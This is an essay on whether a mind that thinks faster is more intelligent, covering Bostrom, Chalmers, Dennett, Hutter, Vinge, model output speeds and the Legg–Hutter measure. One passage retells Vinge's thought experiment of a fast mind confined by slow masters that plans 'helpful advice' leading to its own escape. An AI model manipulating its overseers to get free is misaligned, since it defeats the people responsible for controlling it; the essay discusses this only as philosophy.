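# Speed superintelligence: whether thinking faster amounts to greater intelligence

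## What is speed superintelligence, and how does it differ from the collective and quality kinds?

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes superintelligence in general, on the website Edge, as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". Chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) describes two other forms it could take. A collective superintelligence would consist of very many minds working together, and a quality superintelligence would be a mind that thinks better than ours.

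A mind that thinks exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, might be more intelligent than a person, or it might be equally intelligent and just quicker. This makes speed superintelligence an odd case, since a mind that thinks better than people do is more intelligent than they are, more or less by definition.

### The three kinds

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. It is like a bookkeeper of ordinary ability who closes a firm's yearly accounts in the time it takes to boil a kettle, but whose accounts are only as good as any competent bookkeeper's.

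A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any present mind or group. Leo and Pablo define it in nearly these terms in *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A daily newspaper is a small-scale example, since each morning it carries more reporting than any one of its journalists could produce in a month. No existing newspaper, company or state meets the definition, because Bostrom uses the performance of the early twenty-first century as the baseline, though present-day humanity might come close if the baseline were the Stone Age.

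A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. A dog, however alert, can't read a railway timetable and plan a journey with two changes as a person can. Bostrom compares humans with other animals in this way, and also people who have particular cognitive abilities with people who lack them, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post from a weekly reading group on his book. His definition of quality includes a minimum speed, as Pablo and Leo note in *Quality superintelligence*, so a mind that produced perfect answers once a century would not qualify.

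*Superintelligence 5* compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The comparison also brings out that speed and quality are ways for thinking to be better, whereas putting many minds together looks more like a method for achieving either.

The three kinds of superintelligence suit different work. In serial work, such as long division, each step needs the result of the one before. In parallel work, such as marking exam scripts, the steps are independent, so several people can do them at once. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023), a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his view that collective intelligence does best on problems that break readily into parts, with solutions that people can pursue in parallel and check independently.

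Speed helps with both sorts of work. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found some clever way to complement each other. Organisations can even be slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company's collective intelligence contributes only through procedures that may have taken months or years to work out. People disagree about how far large numbers can substitute for speed. The distinction between the three kinds of superintelligence may also matter less in the long run, since Bostrom expects that any of them could eventually build the others.

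### A brain on faster hardware

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. A whole brain emulation is a program that simulates a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Engineers would build it from a very detailed three-dimensional map of the brain and its neurons.

Bostrom's book calls it fairly likely that artificial intelligence will arrive before emulation, in a passage that Chen also quotes, so the example is not a forecast of what would come first. Emulation is useful to the argument because it holds everything except speed fixed. The program has the memories, habits and blind spots of the person whose brain was emulated, and a faster computer changes none of them. A language model differs from a person in so many ways at once that nobody could say which of its successes came from speed alone.

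A year lasts about 31.56 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one lives through a subjective year (a year as the mind experiences it) in 31.6 seconds of wall-clock time (time on a clock in the outside world). The table compares this with a speed-up of ten thousand.

| Subjective time | Wall-clock time at 10,000× | Wall-clock time at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.36 seconds | 3.6 milliseconds |
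| One year | 53 minutes | 31.6 seconds |
| Eighty years | 70 hours | 42 minutes |
| A thousand years | 36.5 days | 8.8 hours |

Bostrom's own figures agree with those in the table. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his claim that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A book that takes a person ten hours to read would take it 3.6 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years counted around the clock, which is a normal length for a doctorate. At a million times human speed, Bostrom says, the emulation could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and the table gives 8.8 hours.

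Bostrom exaggerates a little when he writes that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed would watch a friend's dropped teacup fall toward the carpet over "several hours". A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which the mind would experience as an hour and a quarter. It would still have time to order a replacement cup and read a scientific paper, but perhaps not to take the nap that Bostrom also imagines.

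An emulation would need more than a faster clock to do a millennium of work in a working day. Bostrom points out elsewhere in the book that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin a permanent decline after a few decades. Both limits depend on subjective time, so an emulation that copied a forty-year-old's brain faithfully enough to include ageing would be eighty after 21 minutes at a million times human speed. To get a thousand years of good work out of it, somebody would have to switch off the ageing or start fresh copies that read their predecessors' notes. Either way, the result would differ from an ordinary human mind in more than speed.

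### The same answers sooner, or longer thought

A faster mind can spend its advantage in two ways, and much of the disagreement about speed and intelligence comes from running them together.

In a pure speed-up, every internal step of the mind runs faster and nothing else changes. The mind has the same thoughts in the same order and reaches the same answers, mistakes included, only sooner. Someone who exchanged letters with it could not tell it from the original.

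The alternative is to let the mind take more steps before it answers. The number of steps is its thinking budget. With a larger budget, the mind can check its work, drop a bad approach and try another, or read up on the subject first, so its answers may change.

A formula makes the exchange exact. Let *n* be the number of steps a mind takes before answering, *s* the number of steps per second at human pace, and *k* the speed-up. The wait for an answer is then

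*T* = *n* / (*k* × *s*).

A pure speed-up keeps *n* the same and divides *T* by *k*. If people are willing to wait as long as before, *T* stays the same and *n* can grow by a factor of *k*. If a person would think about a problem for an hour, a mind running a million times faster could do the same thinking in 3.6 milliseconds. It could also take a full hour of wall-clock time and do 114 years of thinking, or choose something in between, such as a thousand hours of thinking in 3.6 seconds.

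Bostrom's examples shift between using speed to finish a task sooner and using it to do more thinking than any person could. Reading a book in a few seconds only speeds up something people already do. An emulation that fits a millennium of thinking into a working day does the second, since no person has ever spent that long on a line of thought. Bostrom's definition covers both, because what "a human intellect can do" depends on how long that intellect has to work.

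Strictly speaking, a pure speed-up also requires that the mind get all its information at the start. An emulation running at a million times human speed would experience each one-second pause in a conversation with an ordinary person as about eleven and a half days. Unless its operators froze it between sentences, it would have thoughts in that time that the slower original never had.

Chess offers an example of the exchange. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov. A participant in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post about the speed of AI hardware, recalls that chess programs on ordinary commercial hardware still played well below that level, but would have been stronger than Deep Blue if they had run for long enough. Deep Blue needed the supercomputer to do more computation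 within the time allowed by the chess clock.

Today's AI companies sell the two things separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model released in September 2026, has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, which set how much it reasons before and while it answers. Customers can also pay twice the normal rate for a fast mode, according to OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the model at every effort level on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table gives the figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. A token is a unit of text that language models read and write, usually a word or a piece of one.

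| Effort level | Tokens written over the whole index (millions) | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 | 49 | 3.1 | 43 |
| Medium | 18.2 | 46 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 25.6 | 48 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Xhigh | 32.3 | 47 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Max | 54.3 | 45 | 19.2 | 57 |

The speed column barely changes across effort levels. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-6 Astra writes about five times as many tokens, takes about six times as long and scores 14 points more, all because of the larger thinking budget. A machine that ran the same model six times faster would finish a task at max effort in 3.2 minutes, about what the low setting takes now, and score 57 instead of 43. Someone who gave both systems three and a quarter minutes would call the faster one more intelligent, but its finished answers would be no better than those the model already gives at max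 effort.

### Why such speeds might be possible

The usual argument that machines could think faster than humans starts by comparing the components of brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's version. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 120 metres a second or less. Electronic processors can exchange optical signals at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster.

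Signal speed also limits a system's size. Bostrom calculates that if signals must be able to make a round trip between any two parts in under ten milliseconds, a biological brain has to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet.

Because neurons are slow, the brain has time for little more than a hundred sequential operations, and perhaps only a few dozen, in anything it does in under a second. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, which suits recognizing a face but not doing a long calculation. Many of the most useful algorithms are hard to run in parallel, so Bostrom expects large gains for a mind that combines the brain's pattern-matching with fast serial processing.

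None of this shows that a mind made of fast parts would think fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes this objection using the A100, an Nvidia AI chip that runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second. Each cycle lasts less than a nanosecond, but that is too short to do anything useful. Fetching a number takes about 30 cycles from the chip's nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. A language model's basic operation is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). With all the delays included, even the smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100.

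A typical large model has on the order of 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two of these multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds and produce one token. The next token depends on it, so the model cannot write more than about 50 tokens a second in sequence. In 20 milliseconds, this chip completes about 28 million clock cycles, while a neuron at its peak rate could fire four times. So if a token counts as a single step of thought, a ten-million-fold speed advantage in the components can disappear almost entirely at the level of that step.

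The post also argues that the models of its day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It takes a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and concludes that this capacity would be enough to run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. It recommends comparing the total arithmetic done by AI systems and by human beings. Total arithmetic is sensible to measure because it bears on how large a collective the machines could form, but the speed of one train of thought depends on the serial steps. A chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, and a warehouse of chips can serve millions, without any one conversation moving faster.

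*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on *If Anyone Builds It*, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, answers a version of the clock-speed objection. It supposes that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, which it regards as a generous allowance. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and the page puts the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second. Even at one billion switches a second, a machine could do the work of a million spikes in sequence every second, and so think 10,000 times faster than a person. The page concedes that the thousand-operation figure covers the information a spike carries but leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. It says it would be surprising if that computation needed many more than a thousand steps in series, but reports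 no scientific consensus on how many transistors it takes.

These two arguments are compatible. The 20-millisecond figure applies to general-purpose chips running a particular kind of model, which must move its numbers in and out of memory at every layer. The factor of 10,000 describes what existing transistors could do in a machine whose wiring matched the mind it ran. In the discussion under the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models made roughly this point. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion connections could run one to two million times faster than the brain if each connection had its own circuit, and that this would take as much silicon as about 310,000 top-end AI chips. Another participant doubted it, because a single chip of brain-like capacity would be more than a kilometre across, and the speed of light would limit its clock to about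 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer replied that the builders would use thousands of small chips with optical links between them, but that nobody was likely to build it soon, because slower hardware shared by many users earns far more for the same silicon.

Making thought thousands of times faster looks like a matter of cost and design, and no law of physics cited in the exchange forbids it. A millionfold speed-up is much less certain, because it would require almost all of the transistors' switching speed to carry over to the speed of complete thoughts.

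### How fast AI models write today

Late in 2026 the leading models were much slower than this. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the most intelligent model, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their immediate predecessors give a good idea of their speed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 62.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Among other strong models of 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 78.1, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

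Anthropic says Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1, and that its fast mode multiplies the speed by up to 2.5 at double the price (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.1 writes 62.2 tokens a second, so if both gains apply in full, Fable 5.2 would write about 200 tokens a second.

Any comparison with people is rough. A comment under the clock-speed post estimates that 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly produces about one. Adults read about four words a second. On those figures, the standard speeds above are 18 to 31 words a second, which is 18 to 31 times as fast as quick typing and roughly five to eight times as fast as reading. The fast mode of Fable 5.2 might reach 80 words a second, or twenty times reading speed.

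Typing speed overstates how fast people write, because professional writers spend most of the day not typing. An author who finishes 1,000 words in eight hours averages one word every 29 seconds, and even a model that produces 18 words a second is about 500 times as fast. But models also produce words that don't appear in the answer. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra takes 200 seconds to reach the first token of its reply, and it spends most of that time reasoning. Depending on what one counts, a leading model handles text somewhere between five and several hundred times as fast as a person, and the million-fold mind of the thought experiment is still thousands of times faster than that.

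The fastest models are not the most capable ones. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 first for output speed, and neither is among the models it lists as most intelligent. The most capable models also haven't become much faster over the years. The clock-speed post, written when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, estimated that a large model produced 50 tokens a second. The far stronger models of late 2026 write at about that rate or slightly faster at their standard settings, so very little of their improvement can have come from faster serial thought.

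## Is speed part of what we mean by intelligence?

Philosophers disagree about whether a pure speed-up, which gives a mind the same thoughts sooner, would make it more intelligent. David Chalmers assumes it would not, while Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence. Their views are closer than they sound, because Dennett mostly discusses systems too slow for their surroundings, while Chalmers discusses machines that might outpace us.

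### Chalmers's assumption

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, and so on up to superintelligence. Early in the paper he assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a system that gets faster with no other relevant change does not become more intelligent. He states this simplifying assumption in one sentence and gives no argument for it. Just before it, he makes another simplifying assumption, that some measure could assign an intelligence value to any system.

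Chalmers writes "AI+" for artificial intelligence that exceeds the most intelligent human, and he wants to show that human-level AI would soon lead to it. His assumption that greater speed alone isn't greater intelligence keeps that conclusion from following too easily. If speed counted as intelligence, a machine as intelligent as the most intelligent human would become AI+ when run on a faster computer. He keeps to the assumption when he discusses brain emulation. He says that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems, so reaching AI+ from emulation also requires some other method. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might find that method much sooner than we would, but he doesn't count them as AI+ themselves.

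One reason to assume that intelligence and speed are independent is that intelligence can rise without speed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and that the difference isn't one of speed. Independence also requires that speed can rise without intelligence. Suppose two translators produce identical translations, one in a day and the other in an hour. A reader who sees only the pages has no reason to think either is the better translator.

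Ordinary language, however, links speed with intelligence, since we call clever people "quick" and dull people "slow". But a person can be quick for two different reasons. Suppose two pupils add up the numbers from 1 to 100. One notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each come to 101, and gets 5,050. The other adds them one by one, but so fast that both finish at the same time. In the formula for waiting time, *T* = *n* / (*k* × *s*), the pupil who saw the pairs reduced *n*, the number of steps, and the fast adder increased *k*, the speed-up. Most people would call the pupil who saw the pairs more intelligent. Human brains all run at roughly similar speeds, so when one person finishes long before another, it is often because they used a better method, which makes quickness decent evidence of intelligence. It would be much worse evidence about a machine whose owner could change the clock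 speed.

Hutter raises a difficulty for this view. If faster hardware doesn't make a system more intelligent, he says, the same could be said of more efficient software. Two programs might give the same output for every input, though one takes far fewer steps. If we judge by answers alone, the more efficient program is no more intelligent than the other, and the pupil who saw the pairs gets no credit for it, at least on this sum. To call the more efficient program more intelligent, we have to judge the method as well as the answers.

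Chalmers comes close to judging intelligence by answers alone. To avoid arguing about whether machines are conscious, he stipulates that intelligence is to be measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. This stipulation fits awkwardly with the view that intelligence is independent of speed. If it matters when outputs appear, a system that answers in a second differs in its physical outputs from one that answers in a fortnight. Anyone who holds both views has to leave timing out of the measure of behaviour.

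Chalmers's assumption that nothing else relevant changes clearly covers a mind that does the same thinking faster. But a faster mind that uses the time it saves to think for longer, for example by checking its work, gives better answers than before. Chalmers doesn't say whether the extra checking is another relevant change or part of being faster.

### Dennett's fast and slow twins

Dennett wrote *Fast Thinking* (1987) in reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese characters with other Chinese characters so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program.

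Dennett agrees that the physical powers of the brain matter, but thinks the important power is speed. He argues this using *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic once objected that such beings couldn't have brains, because in two dimensions you can't connect even five things to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then be as richly connected as you like, but the waiting would make it slow. He says speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is going on around it in time to fend for itself is not practically intelligent, however complex it is.

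Dennett then imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans tied together with string, a favourite example of Searle's. Both machines compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same abilities, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we may for that reason call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

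If the fast machine takes half a second to notice a car and step back onto the kerb, the slow one takes nearly six days. In a game of chess without a clock, the slow machine would play exactly the same moves as its twin, but a move that took the fast machine three minutes would take the slow one 5.7 years. Whether the slow machine is stupid therefore seems to depend on how quickly the task must be done.

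Dennett would accept much of this, because he says that only relative speed matters. He denies that anything mysterious emerges once a machine passes some critical number of operations a second. In a universe where the events that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing, but it would then be worse than helpless in our universe. Some researchers had suggested that the brains of certain people with Parkinson's disease were terribly slowed down but otherwise normal. Dennett asks whether such patients are demented or only slow, and remarks that the condition is just as crippling either way.

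In the same essay, Dennett guessed that perhaps nothing except organic tissue could run the right program fast enough. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs a hundred thousand times more operations a second than the parallel computers of the 1980s. Dennett would bet that anything with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, was controlled by an organic brain. That bet looks worse now than it did in 1987. Computer programs can drive cars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions, though driving takes less than C-3PO's full range of talents. The argument about the twins doesn't depend on Dennett's guess, because it requires only two machines of very different speeds.

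Other philosophers accept the facts about slow machines but draw a different conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, concludes that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, that would show nothing about whether we understand the languages we speak. This seems right, and it is awkward for Dennett, because we would be slow twins to the aliens and would still understand English.

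The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, suspects that slowness misleads the observer. If you wave a magnet in a dark room, you see no light because your hand moves too slowly to make visible waves, but this doesn't refute the theory that light is an electromagnetic wave. Pinker thinks Searle similarly slowed the computation down until it no longer looked like understanding. On this view, a slow mind may only look mindless, whereas Dennett thinks it lacks something that matters.

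Dennett's own essay gives some support to the milder view. He considers what would follow if digital computers turned out to be too slow to act as genuine intelligences in our world. Engineers who wanted to build such an intelligence would be crushed, but scientists who had written the right program could still claim to have uncovered the essence of mentality. So speed is "of the essence" for getting by in the world, but a theory of what minds are could largely leave it out.

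### How fast is fast enough?

The argument about the twins shows that a mind can be too slow. Dennett doesn't address the separate question of whether a mind that is already fast enough becomes more intelligent by getting faster.

Suppose a task needs *n* steps of thought and the world allows *d* seconds before it is too late. From the formula for waiting time, a mind succeeds only if

*k* ≥ *n* / (*s* × *d*).

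The right-hand side is the minimum speed-up for that task. If *k* is below this minimum, the mind fails, however good its program. Increasing *k* beyond the minimum only lets the mind finish with more time to spare.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 6.9 metres in the half second its driver needs to decide to brake. If the driver thought ten times as fast, the car would stop about 6.2 metres sooner, which could save a pedestrian's life. Thinking even faster could save at most another 0.7 metres, because the rest of the stopping distance depends on the brakes and the tyres.

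But different tasks have different deadlines, and some are too short for people. Dennett mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He says that even the right control program would have been useless if it ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. A person steering the interceptors by hand would presumably fail as well. A faster mind can meet more of these deadlines, so Dennett's reasoning can be extended beyond the human level. If a creature that reacts too slowly to cope with traffic lacks some practical intelligence, then perhaps people also lack some because they are too slow to intercept missiles.

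I find this extension weaker than the original argument, and the common housefly shows why.

A fly can dodge a swung newspaper because it reacts sooner than the person can adjust, but nobody concludes that the fly is more intelligent. Meeting a short deadline may take a good reflex and hardly any thought, so the number of deadlines a creature can meet is a poor guide to its intelligence.

Dennett says a mind loses practical intelligence when the world speeds up around it. A supporter of the extension could argue that, by symmetry, the mind should gain some when the world slows down, but for many necessary conditions, too little does harm and extra doesn't help. People can't think without enough oxygen, for example, but extra oxygen doesn't turn an ordinary person into a genius. A slower world would give a mind more time, and whether the mind became more capable would depend on how it used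 that time.

### Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was sure that a fast mind would do a great deal with its speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over what felt like years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. If the masters took ten seconds to read a message and reply, the prisoner would have 116 days to plan the next one.

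Vinge calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He expects that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 years of experience. "Strong superhumanity" would require more than running a human-equivalent mind faster. He admits it's hard to describe precisely, but thinks the difference is profound. As an illustration, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts it would ever arrive at a human insight.

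So Vinge counts a fast human mind as superhuman but still puts it in a lower class. Elsewhere in the essay, he makes speed sound more important. He writes that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would, he argues, take us as far from our human past as we are from the lower animals. But people overtook natural selection by using a different process, which could reject a bad idea without anything dying, rather than by running the same process faster. Like the pupil who paired the numbers, they saved time through a better method, so the comparison gives no reason to expect an equal leap from clock speed alone.

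Bostrom counts speed as a form of superintelligence because he defines superintelligence by how far a system outperforms the best human brains and leaves open how it does so. *Superintelligence 5* also treats greater speed as one way of being more intelligent. But its list of research projects includes finding measures of intelligence that separate quality from speed, so the reading group evidently saw them as two things to measure.

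Defining intelligence by performance doesn't settle whether speed counts unless we also specify how to compare performances. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, measures a speed superintelligence against a typical human mind. If we compare only finished work, after the same amount of thought, a typical mind doesn't outperform the best brains, however fast it is. Speed makes it superintelligent if we also count the time taken, so that an ordinary report written in a second beats an excellent one written in a month. Speed also makes it superintelligent if the extra thinking it can fit in makes its finished work better than anyone else's.

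### Speeding up the world as well

The cases so far speed up the mind but not the world around it. Hutter considers a virtual world, a computer simulation with intelligent inhabitants, and asks what would happen if its operators ran all of it faster.

The inhabitants would notice nothing within their own world. If their thoughts came twice as fast, so would the ticks of their clocks and the replies of their friends. Any measurement they made would compare one accelerated process with another, so the ratio would be the same as before. They could discover the change only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to have slowed down. Hutter writes that the people there would appear "slower (but not dumber)".

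Hutter considers an extreme case in which the operators keep raising the speed so steeply that an endless future for the inhabitants fits into a finite stretch of real time. To the inhabitants, the outside world would seem to slow towards a halt. Physics probably rules this out, as Hutter says, but the example shows how far speed could increase without anyone inside feeling any cleverer.

People outside the computer could at first record what went on and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only rough statistical properties of the computer. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. A highly efficient society would also compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

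Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, agrees that the inhabitants might not detect a uniform speed-up, but thinks a real case would probably be less uniform. Some processes would keep their old pace, and the inhabitants could compare themselves with those. For example, an inhabitant waiting for the result of a laboratory experiment in the real world would soon notice the speed-up.

What happens to the quality of decisions depends on which part runs faster. The table sets out Hutter's reasoning.

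| What runs faster | What the mind experiences | Effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The mind and its surroundings equally | No change, unless it can see outside | The same decisions, sooner |
| Only the mind | Less new information for each hour of thought, and more time to reflect | Better reasoned, but less informed for the amount of thought |
| Only the surroundings | More new information for each hour of thought, and less time to reflect | Better informed, but less reasoned |

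Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the mind down, and Hutter says this need not make the mind any dumber. He gives the example of a worker with very slow colleagues. If the colleagues sped up, the worker would get more done. This is compatible with Dennett's view because the two have different surroundings in mind. A relatively slow mind does well when its surroundings supply information and leave it time to respond, as prompt colleagues usually do. It does badly when they change before it can respond, as with moving cars.

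Speeding up only the mind comes closest to Bostrom's emulation. Hutter expects the faster mind to become more reflective and make better decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The mind also needs a way of thinking that makes use of the extra time. Many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which produce better results the longer they run. With unlimited computing power, some of them reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but they level off below it on more realistic ones, usually those that involve learning.

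Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a perfect strategy, and someone who knows it can perform the task faster but not more intelligently. Hutter considers whether intelligence in general has such an upper limit, which matters for the formal scores he helped devise. Once minds reached it, they could differ only in their speed and the information they had. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are close to this limit, but if they were, they could understand a recording of the virtual world by watching it in slow motion.

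Replaying a recording of a mind in slow motion would also help distinguish Vinge's two grades. If the mind were weakly superhuman, a person could follow any part of the recording, because each thought would be an ordinary human thought. Nobody could follow a thousand years of such thinking in full, because watching it at human speed would take a thousand years. If the mind were strongly superhuman, even a short extract might be baffling.

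Hutter concludes that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

### Dropping the word "intelligent"

Chalmers grants him the point and illustrates it in his reply with the Manhattan Project, which occupied hundreds of brilliant people for about five years in building the first atomic bombs. He imagines a being that could achieve as much in a single second, and says it would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as a human is beyond a dog. To fit five years into one second, the being would have to work about 158 million times faster than a person. It would also have to do the work of hundreds of people at once, but none of its individual thoughts would need to be better than a physicist's.

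That is surprising coming from Chalmers, who had assumed that speed adds nothing to intelligence. His solution is to separate improvements in speed from improvements in the algorithm, which he thinks we can do reasonably well, and then stipulate which of them to call an increase in "intelligence". If a stipulation is enough, the dispute may be mostly about how to use the word.

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is verbal, which roughly means that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People can agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment and still argue about whether he went round the squirrel. Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and its synonyms,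 then look for something the parties still disagree about that was part of the original dispute.

The twins can be described without the words "intelligent", "clever" or "smart". Both machines compute the same function, but only the fast one can cross a road. Given enough years, the slow one plays chess just as well. Chalmers and Dennett could agree on all of this. One could then distinguish speed-blind intelligence, which depends on what a mind produces regardless of how long it takes, from timed intelligence, which depends on what it gets right before circumstances change. The twins have equal speed-blind intelligence but very unequal timed intelligence. Dennett calls being a mind an "honorific" when he withholds it from the slow machine, which suggests that he saw the classification as partly a choice.

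Dennett's disagreement with Maudlin is harder to settle by clarifying words. Even if we ban the word "mind" as well, we can still ask whether there is anything it is like to be the machine made of beer cans as it spends weeks on a single sentence. That question is not about how to use the word "intelligent". Maudlin concludes that slowness would not rule out such experience. Dennett leaves consciousness for another occasion in *Fast Thinking*, so the essay leaves open whether he would disagree.

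Some disagreements about capacities also remain when the word "intelligence" is banned. Vinge thinks that no amount of speed would give a dog human insight, while someone else might think that an ordinary human mind, with enough time, could work out anything a better mind could. They would disagree about what the fast mind can do, whatever they called it. People can also disagree about how quickly the benefits of longer thought run out, or how much a fast mind could accomplish while it waited for slow experiments. Evidence and argument could settle these questions, but agreeing on a definition could not. By Chalmers's standards, the dispute over speed is therefore only partly verbal.

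The verbal part can have serious consequences too, as Chalmers points out, when a law or contract depends on what a word means. If a treaty banned building superintelligence, the owner of an emulation running at a million times human speed would need to know whether the ban applied, and could not work that out from a complete list of the emulation's abilities alone.

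## What score do formal definitions of intelligence give a sped-up mind?

A formal definition of intelligence is a calculation, so we can work out how it scores a mind that runs a million times faster. The best-known definition gives the fast and slow minds the same score. Others score the fast mind higher, some modestly and some by the full factor of a million, depending on whether they time the test or penalize computation.

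### The Legg–Hutter measure

After comparing ten definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...". Shane Legg is an AI researcher, and his co-author is the Marcus Hutter who answered Chalmers. They turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

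Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score. The other symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does next, given everything it has seen and done so far. The agent can be a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze, a board game or an exam. The environment and the agent take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward.
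- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

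The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an agent that predicted with such formulas would lose reward in the simple environments that count most.

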